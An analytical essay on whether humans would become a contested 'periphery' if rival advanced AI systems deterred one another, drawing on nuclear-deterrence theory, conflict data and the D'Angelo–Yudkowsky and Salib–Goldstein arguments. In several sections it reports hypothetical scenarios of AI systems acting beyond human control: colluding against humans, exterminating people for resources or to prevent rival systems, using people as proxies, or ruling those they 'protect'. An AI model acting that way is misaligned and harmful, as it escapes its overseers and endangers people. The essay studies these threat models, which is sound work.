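# Humans as the periphery when AI systems deter one another

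## What does it mean to call humans the periphery of a contest between AI systems?

Strategists call something peripheral to a rivalry when it has value but no rival would risk its own ruin to defend it. A conjecture about advanced AI applies this idea to humans. If several AI systems with conflicting aims deterred one another, much as nuclear-armed states do, their rivalry might shift to things that none of them would risk ruin over. Those things might include people and their land, power stations and factories.

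Few writers have addressed this exact conjecture. It combines ideas from nuclear strategy, the history of European empires, and short, often informal arguments about AI. The rivals are advanced AI systems with conflicting aims that act on their own account rather than on orders from a government or company.

### Deterrence, stalemate, core and periphery

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make the attacker lose more than it could gain. Suppose two supermarket chains share a town. Either could sell below cost until the other closed its main store, but the other would cut its prices too, and both would lose more than the whole town is worth to them, so neither starts. The threat works in both directions, which puts the chains in a stalemate, where neither can defeat the other at a loss it would accept and both know it. Each chain's main store is its core,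 the thing it will risk ruin to defend. Now a builder puts up a housing estate at the edge of town, with one independent grocer. Both chains would like the estate's customers, but neither would start a ruinous price war over them. The estate and its grocer, who had no say in the matter, are the periphery.

The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position for much of the Cold War. By the late 1960s each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, and neither attacked the other's territory. Afghanistan belonged to neither core. When Soviet forces invaded it in 1979, the United States armed the Afghan insurgents who fought them. The insurgents had their own reasons to fight, but for Washington they were also a proxy, a group that fights or works for a more powerful sponsor and so lets the sponsor avoid acting openly. If American and Soviet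 forces had started shooting at each other there and the fighting had spread to Europe, that would have been escalation, the growth of a limited conflict into a larger one, up to direct attack on the rivals' cores.

A rival's core can extend beyond its own territory. The United States, for example, promised to treat an attack on its NATO allies as an attack on itself. Strategists call such a promise extended deterrence. If the other side believes the promise, the third party it covers is no longer in the periphery.

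The stalemate has to be common knowledge as well as real. Peter Salib, a law professor who has modelled conflict between humans and AI systems with Simon Goldstein, explained why in *44*, an interview with Filan (2025) for a podcast on AI safety research. Drawing on Chris Blattman's book *Why We Fight*, he argued that rivals go to war when they disagree about each side's chances of winning, not simply because the outcome is uncertain. If both agree that the odds are 60 to 40, the weaker side can settle for less.

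Suppose two rivals are contesting a prize worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The stronger expects 60 − 20 = 40 from war and the weaker expects 40 − 20 = 20, so any division that gives the stronger between 40 and 80 leaves both better off than fighting. If the weaker wrongly believes it has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 90 − 20 = 70. The two expectations then add up to 110, which is more than the prize, so no division can satisfy both.

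Talk does little to close such a gap, because a weak party can boast as easily as a strong one. Salib said that in such cases the parties may need a small fight to find out who is telling the truth. Filan, who cautioned that he is no historian, had wondered whether the proxy conflicts of the Cold War served this purpose. If so, a periphery would be useful to the rivals as a testing ground, even if it contained nothing they valued.

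### The claim in five steps

The conjecture needs each of the following to be true.

1. Rival AI systems reach a stalemate. If one system pulls far ahead instead, it can take what it wants, and there is no contest for anyone to be peripheral to.
2. Their aims still conflict. A stalemate takes away one way of settling a quarrel and leaves the quarrel.
3. Something valuable lies outside every rival's core. A system that would risk ruin over every server and every mine leaves nothing over for a periphery.
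4. The rivals do not expect contests there to reach a core. The political scientist Glenn Snyder's stability–instability paradox, the claim that a more stable balance at the highest level of violence makes lower levels less stable, bears on this step.
5. Humans, or what they own, are in that outside. People drop out of the periphery if some system would risk ruin to defend them.

The second step does not require hostility. In a toy example he gave Filan, Salib imagined an AI that values finding prime numbers above everything else. There is no largest prime, so the AI always wants more, and hardware limits how many it can find. Salib argued that such a system might go on hiring people to sweep around its server racks, even if it were much better at sweeping, because this would keep its chips free for primes. If we add a second system, which Salib did not, and it wants the same chips for some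 other purpose, the two are rivals over every new data centre. They may also be rivals over the sweepers, because Salib's reason for one AI to keep people around gives each of the two a reason to want them on its own side.

The fifth step assumes that AI systems can still ruin one another but people can no longer ruin them. Salib and Goldstein's model has two players, humans and AI systems. It is restricted to systems that are strong enough to threaten people but still have something to fear from them, so people can do some of the deterring. The periphery conjecture concerns AI systems more powerful than those. If people could still ruin them, people would be a rival with a core of their own.

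### D'Angelo and Yudkowsky on a balance of power

The closest parallel to the conjecture in the AI debate is a Twitter exchange between Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora and then a member of OpenAI's board, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone. A reader copied it into the comments under Ngo's short story *The Witness*, published on 3 December 2023, saying the exchange was six months old. It therefore probably dates from June 2023 or somewhat later.

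D'Angelo asked for the strongest arguments against a hopeful outcome in which strong AI is widely accessible, but a balance of power between AI systems, or between humans empowered by AI, lets the law be enforced and keeps things stable. Yudkowsky replied that there would be a balance of power among superintelligences, "but not with us in it". He argued that they could make "logical handshakes" with each other (roughly, bargains that each can verify the other will keep) or build cognitive systems that they all trust, and would then form a natural coalition that excludes mammals.

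D'Angelo answered with the example of lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share the same jargon and deal with one another far more often than with the citizens they represent. They could collude against everyone else, but the system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together cannot casually exterminate the non-lawyers. A commenter under the story disagreed, arguing that they plainly could if "lawyer" covered everyone who carries out or enforces the law, including soldiers and police.

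If the commenter is right, motive is what protects citizens, and D'Angelo had already shifted his argument to motive. He wrote that even if lawyers could do it, they would not want to, since it would leave them worse off and go against their values, and he expected the same of AI. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that building even one AI like that is the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the aims its makers intend. If that problem isn't solved, a coalition of AI systems has no instrumental interest in protecting people, meaning that protecting them would not serve any of its other goals.

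Yudkowsky, pressed on the point, gave three reasons an AI might want to exterminate people. People might build other superintelligences that compete with it for resources. It might want to carry out large projects that happen to be lethal, such as building so many fusion plants that cooling them boils the oceans. Or it might want the atoms people are made of. D'Angelo thought that stopping people from building rivals would be much easier than killing them all, and that a system with that much power could easily preserve humanity. He also doubted that atoms were scarce. David Xu objected that when the gap in power is large enough, the easiest way to stop an opponent is to destroy it. D'Angelo replied that he might kill an ant that got into his house but would not spend his time hunting every ant outside.

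He also thought it unlikely that an AI would place no value on humans. Yudkowsky answered that a system which valued them even slightly could copy their minds onto a computer the size of a basketball, give them a million happy years in a few days, and still take everything else. He added that nobody knows how to build an AI that would prefer even this.

In a stalemate, the worry about people building new competitors matters more than Yudkowsky's short list suggests. When no AI system can defeat another, a newcomer could tip the balance, so the existing systems would have reason to watch, recruit or stop people able to build one. This is an inference from Yudkowsky's argument, not a claim he made.

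Neither Yudkowsky nor the programmer George Hotz, who debated him in August 2023, predicted that AI systems would fight over people. Yudkowsky envisions a coalition of AI systems, which would require them to be very good at trusting each other. Hotz doubts that they would be. *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz's blog post from the day after, uses the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as a test. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would find a way to cooperate in it. Hotz thinks they would betray each other, because he expects AI systems to remain inscrutable masses of numbers and never become formal systems whose behavior another party could prove in advance. He introduces the post as speculation, and neither man had experimental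 evidence for his view.

The periphery conjecture requires rivals that cannot defeat each other, but it does not require the coalition. If Hotz is right that these rivals would distrust one another, they would have even more reason for conflict.

### Four outcomes for humans

All five steps could hold without anyone being harmed. They leave people exposed, but several outcomes could follow.

The rivals could fight over people. They might sabotage or seize what people own, or recruit people as proxies. In the invented town, the chains undercut each other on the new estate until the grocer closes, though neither chain was hostile to him.

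The rivals could also agree to partition a periphery instead of fighting over it. European powers did both with other peoples' territories. Partition requires a prize that can be divided, and Salib suggested to Filan that the Cold War may have lacked one, since there can be only one global hegemon. Yudkowsky's coalition is closer to partition than to war, and it illustrates how peace among the strong can be as bad for everyone else as a fight. Peace may even be worse, because a weaker party has some bargaining power when two rivals both want its support.

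Under protection, one or more rivals treat an attack on people as an attack on themselves, or the balance among the rivals upholds a law that also covers people. D'Angelo hoped for the latter. Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, points to a difficulty with it. An AI guarding someone's home cannot wait for an attack before responding, because another AI might cut off the power or burn out the guardian's processor with a laser. To protect the home, it would have to monitor and control far more of the world, possibly all of it. If attack is that much easier than defence, the protected people would live under the protector's rule, and the protector's rivals would see this as a power grab.

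Finally, the rivals might leave people alone. Salib and Goldstein call one mild equilibrium of their model "ignoring each other". The AI systems collect resources elsewhere (the example is Jupiter) while people carry on with their own, and both sides avoid the losses of a war. D'Angelo's ant analogy is a less flattering picture of being ignored. People are safe in this position only if the stronger party's projects don't harm them from a distance. An AI that boiled the oceans for cooling, for example, could harm people without having thought about them.

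Salib also described a case between indifference and protection. He said no military barrier stops the United States from seizing Guatemala's natural resources, but it refrains because seizure costs something and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. The general point about trade is sound, but Guatemala is an awkward example. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of its elected government, largely because the US government feared Soviet influence there. Guatemala had long been selling coffee by then, but the trade did not keep it safe once one superpower saw it as ground the other might gain.

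The same distinction limits a more general argument for optimism. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that agents with conflicting goals, across species and among human groups, have frequently settled into equilibria short of catastrophe, and that there is no reason to expect different odds between humans and AI. Because the agents in this pattern are all powerful, it is decent support for a stalemate among AI systems but much weaker evidence about what happens to a party that cannot hurt the others. An equilibrium can spare the powerful while badly harming a third party, as happened to Afghans.

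### AI systems acting for themselves, and states using AI

Much of the writing about deterrence and AI treats states as the players. One example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposal modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the theory as holding that if states can detect and deter one another's attempts to develop superintelligence, they can perhaps delay it until the world is ready. In this scheme governments both make and heed the threats, and AI is what the threats are about.

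Who is in the periphery depends on whether the rivals are states using AI or AI systems acting for themselves. A government normally counts its own population as part of its core, if only because it draws its soldiers, taxes and workers from it. When states use AI against each other, the people in the periphery are therefore mostly those of other states, as they were in the Cold War. An AI system acting for itself has no population it must defend to survive, unless it depends on human labour or its makers gave it a lasting concern for someone. All of humanity could be in the periphery of such a system.

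Nearly all the evidence comes from contests between human powers, such as nuclear states and colonial empires. There is no record of a stalemate between independent AI systems, so any lesson drawn from states has to hold despite the differences between a state and an AI. D'Angelo asked about AI systems "or humans empowered by AI", but Yudkowsky answered only for AI systems with goals of their own.

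## Why would a stalemate move conflict to weaker targets?

In 1954 (some authors say 1956), the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart remarked that to the extent that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it raised the chance of "limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* presents this as a common view among Western strategists, who were then working out what it would mean for the Soviet Union to have the bomb too.

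Glenn Snyder developed the idea further in his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". A nuclear balance is stable, as the term is used here, when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Snyder argued that the more stable the nuclear balance is, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence". Later writers called this the "stability–instability paradox", a name Snyder did not use himself (Kroenig and Trager 2015, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*).

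### Snyder's argument, step by step

Snyder was thinking of Europe, and Kurita reconstructs his argument from the situation there in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*. Early in the Cold War, Western planners assumed that the Soviet Union and its allies had the stronger armies. To compensate, the United States threatened to answer even a conventional invasion with a nuclear attack on the Soviet homeland, a policy the Eisenhower administration announced in 1954 as massive retaliation. The threat was believable while the Soviet Union could do little in return. It became less believable once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, because carrying it out would have been suicidal for the United States.

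From then on, neither side had a good reason to use its strategic nuclear weapons except in reply to a nuclear attack, so those weapons no longer deterred smaller attacks. Kurita concludes that conflict below the nuclear level becomes almost what it would be if neither side had nuclear weapons, and that the side with the stronger army is freer to use it.

Snyder compared a stable nuclear balance with an unstable one. He wrote that if neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, they will be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war" than they would be if the balance were unstable.

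Kroenig and Trager, in an unpublished draft, use a simple model to explain why an unstable nuclear balance would prevent conventional war. Two states each decide whether to start a conventional war. If either does, both must then decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose State 1 could destroy most of State 2's missiles by striking first. Once a conventional war began, State 1 would be tempted to strike. State 2 would know this and would rather launch its missiles than lose them, and State 1, expecting a launch, would have even more reason to strike. Both states can foresee that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If State 1 loses its first-strike advantage, a state that is unhappy enough with the status quo can fight a conventional war and expect it to stay conventional.

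The result depends on states choosing whether to start a nuclear war. Kroenig and Trager note that the effect can reverse if nuclear war instead happens by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets more severe. A less stable nuclear balance may then make a strong power hold back, which makes an attack more attractive to a weaker one. Kroenig and Trager expect this to be the exception. In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), Kapur accepted that the paradox had encouraged US–Soviet violence but denied that it explained the fighting between India and Pakistan.

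Snyder's "lower levels" are less violent ways of fighting, not weaker targets, and the victim that worried his contemporaries was Western Europe, which the United States had promised to defend. Extending his argument to the periphery requires assuming that rivals can lower the risk of escalation by choosing a less important place as well as a less destructive weapon. Snyder came close to this in *Deterrence and Defense*, where he wrote of "a range of minor ventures" that the Soviet Union could undertake with impunity even though some chance of retaliation remained. Park makes the assumption explicit in writing about the conflicts of 2025. Park argues that even if one side in a war has no nuclear weapons, as with Ukraine or Iran, the nuclear balance between the outside powers backing the two sides puts a "strategic ceiling" on the war, which keeps it from spreading across the world but leaves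 room for brutal conventional fighting.

### An illustration in numbers

A simple inequality shows what this step depends on. Neither it nor its numbers come from Snyder, and the numbers are invented. A contest pays if

sV − c > qL

where s is the chance of success, V the value of the prize, c the cost of the contest, q the chance that the contest escalates to ruin, and L the loss if it does. Let an attack on a rival's core have an even chance of success and a prize worth 100, and let a contest in the periphery have the same odds but a prize worth only 10.

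| | s | V | c | L | Gain before escalation risk (sV − c) | Pays only if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Periphery | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 |

An attack on the core is very likely to bring the ruinous response that deterrence threatens. Even if the chance of ruin, q, is only 0.2, the attacker would lose 200 on average for a gain of 30, so it does not attack. The peripheral contest is worth 3, which justifies the risk only if the chance of ruin is below 0.003, or about one in 330.

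A smaller prize is, by itself, a reason to fight less. If q were 0.2, as it is at the core, the peripheral contest would be an even worse bet than the attack on the core, since it would risk the same 200 for a gain of 3. It becomes attractive only if q falls much faster than the prize as the rivals move away from each other's cores. In this example, the gain falls by a factor of 10, and q has to fall by a factor of more than 66.

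Snyder's argument is about q, the chance that a conflict turns nuclear. In Kroenig and Trager's unstable world, q is close to 1 for a conventional war because both sides expect any such war to turn nuclear. A stable balance lowers q, so contests that were not worth the risk before become worth it. The effect depends on how low q falls and whether the rivals can tell how low it is.

### Jervis's doubts

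The political scientist Robert Jervis restated the paradox in 1984 in almost the same terms as Snyder. He accepted the logic but doubted that rivals could count on it in practice. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he described how some observers applied the idea to Soviet policy in Africa. They thought the Soviet Union used the nuclear stalemate as protection so that it could send military aid, surrogate troops and even its own forces into areas it had not controlled before.

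He himself emphasized how deterrence could fail. A crisis might lead to a limited use of force, which could grow in various ways into all-out war even if neither side wanted one. He called this possibility significant but impossible to quantify. Nuclear war could also destroy both sides within days or even hours, so neither could be sure of having time to negotiate once escalation began.

Jervis's doubt seriously weakens the periphery conjecture. In the illustration, a contest is worthwhile if q is 0.002 but not if it is 0.004, and no government could tell the two apart. Jervis also observed that the superpowers had been careful with each other. By his count, they had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one included 1973, and in earlier crises each had made concessions to stay away from the brink. Rivals confident that small conflicts would stay small would have had less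 reason for such care.

### The red-line and brinkmanship readings

Kurita complains that scholars have never agreed on how to define the stability–instability paradox, and especially not on how it works. In 2017 Christopher Watterson separated two readings that others had mixed together. Johnson uses the same division in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024) and reports that strategists and policymakers mostly hold the first reading.

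On the red-line reading, each side knows the other will not cross a certain line, because crossing it would ruin them both. Conflict below the line is therefore safe, or at least no more dangerous than it would be without nuclear weapons. A state starts a small conflict because it expects the fighting to stay below the line.

On the brinkmanship reading, a state starts a limited conflict because the conflict might not stay small. This reading draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. No government can credibly threaten to destroy itself over a border province, but it can send troops to a place where a frightened officer on either side might open fire. From then on, neither government fully controls what happens. Both are in danger, and the one less willing to bear the risk gives way. Schelling wrote in 1966 that raising the risk of a larger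 war is a main consequence of limited war and potentially a main purpose of fighting one. Schram (2025) uses this passage as the epigraph to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*.

If the red-line reading is right, small conflicts should almost never grow, and the side with the stronger local forces should usually win them. If the brinkmanship reading is right, some small conflicts should grow or come close to it, because neither side would concede for fear of escalation if both knew it couldn't happen. The side with more resolve should win, even if it is the weaker one.

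They also differ on where the fighting should happen. A rival that trusts the red line has reason to stay well away from the other's core, while one that wants to apply pressure has reason to fight close enough to it to alarm its opponent. The second rival may not care about the place itself, so people there can be caught up in the contest even if they own nothing that either side wants.

The illustrative inequality fits the red-line reading better because it counts the expected loss qL only for the side that starts the contest. Under brinkmanship, the rival faces a similar expected loss and may concede something elsewhere to remove it. A side could then rationally start a contest in the hope of such a concession, even if the contest is a net loss by the inequality.

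The historical record is weak evidence for which reading is right. Johnson points out that no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and that most case studies concern the same two pairs of rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. If every peripheral contest carried a q of 0.003, the level at which it stops being worthwhile in the illustration, a hundred of them would still pass without a disaster about 74% of the time, so a clean record is little evidence that the risk is lower than that.

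Johnson sides with the brinkmanship view and calls the safety of the red line an illusion. He supports this with fictional scenarios of a US–Chinese crisis over Taiwan in which both sides use AI-enabled weapons. He offers them as illustrations, so they show how escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

Snyder listed events that could upset the nuclear balance from below, including a limited war that one side is in danger of losing and a limited nuclear strike by the opponent. He wrote that any of these could sharply increase the losses from not striking first. Small conflicts can therefore destroy the stability that makes them tempting. On this point Snyder was closer to brinkmanship than the usual summary of his argument suggests.

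The answer may differ from one crisis to another. Bell and Macdonald (2019) treat "stability-instability" and "brinkmanship" as two of four models of a nuclear crisis. Which model applies depends on how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how much control the two sides have over events. If this is right, two rivals who get through one small conflict safely could still be in great danger in the next.

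### How much force to bring

Rivals also decide how hard to fight, a choice that standard accounts of brinkmanship leave out by treating a crisis as a pure test of resolve. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, models a challenger that chooses how much military power to use. More power improves its odds in the local fight but also raises the risk that the fight ends in catastrophe. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolved of the two, the less power the challenger uses.

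In the illustration, the peripheral prize is worth 10 and the loss at stake is 1,000. An extra percentage point of success is worth 0.1, and an increase of only 0.0001 in q, the chance of ruin, would cancel that gain. Even before counting the cost of the extra troops, each added point of success is worth having only if it raises the chance of ruin by less than 0.01 percentage points. A challenger in that position therefore sends a small force or none.

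Powell's main result on the paradox is that a less stable nuclear balance makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. He calls a balance less stable when the trade-off is sharper, so that each additional unit of force adds more risk. The result looks at first like the opposite of Snyder's view that lower-level conflict becomes more likely as the balance grows more stable.

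Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a low level of conflict. Snyder had in mind a conventional war in Europe, which would have been enormous. In Powell's model, a challenger facing a sharper trade-off gives up large operations and settles for small ones. Both arguments imply that a very stable stalemate leaves room for large conventional wars. They differ on the smallest conflicts, which in Powell's model are what remains when larger ones have become too dangerous.

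Schram questions the link between force and risk. He assumes that danger builds up with time, since a long war gives more opportunities for a false alarm, a misread map or an attack on the enemy's command systems. Evenly matched armies fight for longest, so extra force can lower the risk of escalation if it makes the war short and one-sided. In his model a war between two nuclear powers turns nuclear with probability

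n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)])

where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n measures how accident-prone the situation is, and α sets how fast wars end by conventional means. Take n = 0.1 and α = 0.25, which are again invented values. An even fight (p = 0.5) then goes nuclear about 9% of the time, and a lopsided one (p = 0.9) about 3.5% of the time. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops into Hungary in November 1956 and crushed the revolution there in eight days, when Powell's model would lead us to expect restraint. For people in the path of such an operation, a low risk of escalation is no comfort.

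In Schram's model, raising the nuclear risk always makes war between the two powers less likely, but it can make it more likely that one of them seizes a disputed asset without a fight. This happens when neither side values the asset much, because the defender then has little reason to run a nuclear risk for it, and the challenger knows this. Since a periphery consists of such assets, the model suggests asking whether one rival will take it unopposed, as well as whether the rivals will fight over it.

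### Safer small conflicts and diverted rivalry

Krepon writes that nuclear stalemate "channeled" the superpowers' competition into "safer" pursuits. The two words imply different reasons for the shift. "Safer" means that stalemate makes a small conflict less likely to end in ruin, so more small conflicts are worth starting. "Channeled" suggests that the superpowers had a fixed amount of rivalry, so any conflict that stalemate blocked at the core had to happen elsewhere.

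Snyder's argument supports only the claim about safety. He said that rivals in a stable balance would be less inhibited, which does not imply that they want anything in the periphery more than they did before. The same conclusion follows from the inequality, because whether the peripheral contest is worthwhile depends on its own s, V, c, q and L, and closing off the core changes none of them. If q stays above 0.003, the contest is still not worthwhile, however frustrated the rivals are elsewhere.

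Kurita's comparison with a world without nuclear weapons also limits the safety claim. When q is zero, its lowest possible value, the peripheral contest is worth 3, the same as if nobody had ruinous weapons. On the red-line reading, then, stalemate can at most restore the amount of small conflict that would have happened without such weapons. The diversion claim is stronger because it implies that a stalemate produces more conflict in the periphery than there would have been without one.

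A stalemate could still move conflict to weaker targets, but only for reasons outside Snyder's argument. It might free soldiers and money for use elsewhere, which would lower c. The Cold War is a poor example because, as Schram notes, both alliances spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional war in Europe. A rival that cannot seize existing factories might also put a higher value on land where it could build new ones. Or the aim might be to hurt the opponent. Krepon says one object of the superpowers' "safer" pursuits was to impose penalties on the adversary without direct conflict, and a place that is worthless in itself can serve that purpose. In the last two cases V goes up, but only because of what those rivals want.

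Rival AI systems in a stalemate would behave differently depending on which claim is true. If stalemate only makes small conflicts safer, the danger to humans depends on how confident the systems are that a conflict over humans would stay small, and a system that doubted this would leave them alone. If stalemate redirects rivalry toward weaker targets, the danger to humans would grow as the systems made their own cores harder to attack, even if the risk of escalation stayed the same.

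## Did nuclear stalemate increase smaller wars, and who paid for them?

Snyder's argument implies that two states with nuclear weapons should have more low-level clashes than the same two states would have without them. Nobody can observe the same pair without its weapons, so every test has to compare it with a substitute. Published results disagree largely because researchers have chosen different substitutes.

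### Nuclear pairs and other pairs

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared nuclear pairs with all other pairs of states, counting minor disputes separately from wars. As the stability-instability paradox predicts, the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but the two took more risks in less intense disputes.

Bell and Miller (2013) repeated the analysis with Rauchhaus's own data and code. They reproduced his numbers but found a computational error that, they wrote, had exaggerated the deterrent effect several million times over. The original estimate implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely than other pairs to fight a war. No historical record is long enough to support such a number. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, counted only 1,115 pair-years (one pair of states observed for one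 year) between 1954 and 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have low-level conflicts. The extra low-level conflict between nuclear states disappeared once Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair had fought before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought three wars by 1971, before either had the bomb. If bitter rivals are the states most likely to build the bomb, nuclear pairs will look prone to conflict even if the bomb changes nothing. Bell and Miller also offered explanations for the lack of wars that don't depend on nuclear weapons. Most nuclear states are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers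 is ruinous.

Their result is weaker evidence against the paradox than it may sound, because a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance when there is too little data. Bailo and Goldsmith's data include 44 nuclear pairs, 25 of which had no recorded conflict. Any estimate of how nuclear weapons affect fighting between their owners therefore depends on the other 19.

Other studies compare nuclear pairs only with each other. Early and Asal (2018), in *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, did this for 1950 to 2001, using an index of how far each state could threaten the other's existence. States that could pose such a threat were more willing to use force, especially under the conditions the paradox describes. However, this ability did not deter attacks, which fits poorly with the idea that mutual fear prevents conflict at the highest level.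 Kroenig and Trager also compare only nuclear pairs in the empirical half of their draft, and link more stable balances with more conventional conflict.

Neither comparison can show how these states would have behaved with no nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the two largest arsenals, also had more to quarrel about than most states, so arsenal size may partly be a proxy for the breadth of a state's ambitions.

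### Three nuclear pairs and their synthetic counterparts

Bailo and Goldsmith objected to pooling every pair of countries in the world. A pair such as Botswana and Costa Rica, which nobody expects to fight or to build nuclear weapons, counts as much as India and Pakistan. Including thousands of such pairs makes the non-nuclear world look unusually peaceful. On their scale of conflict from 0 to 6, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01, but the gap shows little about the effect of nuclear weapons.

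They used a method called synthetic control instead. For India and Pakistan, they first selected other pairs with similar records of conflict before 1990, the year they treat Pakistan as having become a nuclear state. They then calculated the weighted mixture of those pairs that best matched the real pair's conflict up to 1990, using 21 indicators such as distance, trade and relative military strength. The level of conflict in that mixture after 1990 is their estimate of how much India and Pakistan would have fought had they not both been nuclear states. They did this for three pairs.

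| Pair | Both nuclear from | Main ingredients of the synthetic pair | Actual conflict afterwards, compared with the synthetic pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | About the same |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Lower |

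Only one of the three pairs fits the general form of the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version, derived from Powell's model, in which conflict should rise only where the weaker state cares more about the dispute. Pakistan meets that condition over Kashmir, and North Korea meets it over its own survival, but conflict rose only in Pakistan's case. China and India both cared little about their border, so the narrower version predicted no increase there.

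Each result has limits. The data stop in 2010, which leaves only four years of data on a nuclear North Korea and excludes the 2020 border clash in which Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers. The rise for India and Pakistan looks larger partly because the scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same fatality score, so the 1999 war counts as much as the far bloodier wars of 1965 and 1971. Unlike those wars, it also followed several years of clashes, which raises the five-year average. Bailo and Goldsmith date the start of the Kashmir insurgency to 1987, three years before they count the two countries as nuclear, so some of the later violence may have happened anyway.

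The data do not go back far enough to build a synthetic version of the United States and the Soviet Union. In the plain record, conflict between the two rose after the Americans acquired the bomb in 1945, did not clearly jump again when the Soviets acquired it in 1949, and fell over the longer run. Snyder devised his theory for this pair, but the pair does not clearly fit it, at least if we count only clashes between them.

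### Kargil and Cuba

Supporters of both readings of the paradox cite Kargil. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and India's home minister, L. K. Advani, announced that Pakistan's ability to make trouble in Kashmir was now limited. The American Prospect (2002) recounts that Pakistani infantry crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, at three points the following winter and surprised the Indians. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting that followed in 1999. India used its army and air force to retake the heights but did not cross the line, and Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure.

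The red-line reading fits the outcome, since the war stayed small and India, which had more conventional power, won. The brinkmanship reading, which Powell's model supports, better explains why Pakistan attacked at all. If both sides had been sure that the war could not turn nuclear, India could have used its whole army, so the risk that a large Indian counterattack would escalate to nuclear war protected Pakistan.

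Much depends on why India stayed behind the line, and specialists disagree about the reason. Sumit Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons restrained India, and that a government that had just defied the world by testing its own would not have cared much about its image. S. Paul Kapur cites India's then army chief, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question. They add that scholars probably study this war because it seems to fit the theory, which makes it a poor test.

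India's restraint did not last. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists further crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and in the last three India struck across the Line of Control.

Kargil is also an odd example of a periphery. Bailo and Goldsmith judge Pakistan to be more resolved than India because Pakistanis connect Kashmir with their country's survival. If so, Kashmir is close to Pakistan's core, and India and Pakistan, the one pair with a clear rise in conflict, are a poor guide to what happens in a periphery.

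The Cuban missile crisis was a superpower contest over a third country. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly installed nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from another American-backed invasion and partly to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. Cuba had not been a direct nuclear threat to the United States before, but the missiles put American cities within range. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. That day American ships also dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

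The superpowers settled the crisis between themselves. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles, while Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Castro learned of the deal only after Khrushchev had announced it. Kennedy's promise gave Cuba some security, but Cuba's government had not negotiated it, and the country had spent two weeks at risk of being the first destroyed.

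The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that a quarrel over a third country can endanger the rivals' own territory. It is less useful as evidence about the effects of a mature stalemate, because in 1962 the United States could hit the Soviet Union much harder than the Soviet Union could hit back.

Ukraine is a more recent example. The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* dismisses most of the 135 Russian "nuclear threats" that the media counted between February 2022 and the end of 2024. It makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons.

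### The dead

Kargil mostly killed soldiers of the two nuclear states, but the largest wars of the Cold War mostly killed people from states without nuclear weapons. Lacina and Gleditsch, in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (2005), compiled battle deaths for 1946 to 2002. They counted soldiers and civilians killed in combat, but not people who died of hunger or disease or were massacred away from the fighting. In round numbers, their dataset gives 1.25 million battle deaths for the Korean War, 2.1 million for Vietnam between 1955 and 1975, 560,000 for Afghanistan between 1978 and 2002, and 160,000 for Angola between 1975 and 2002.

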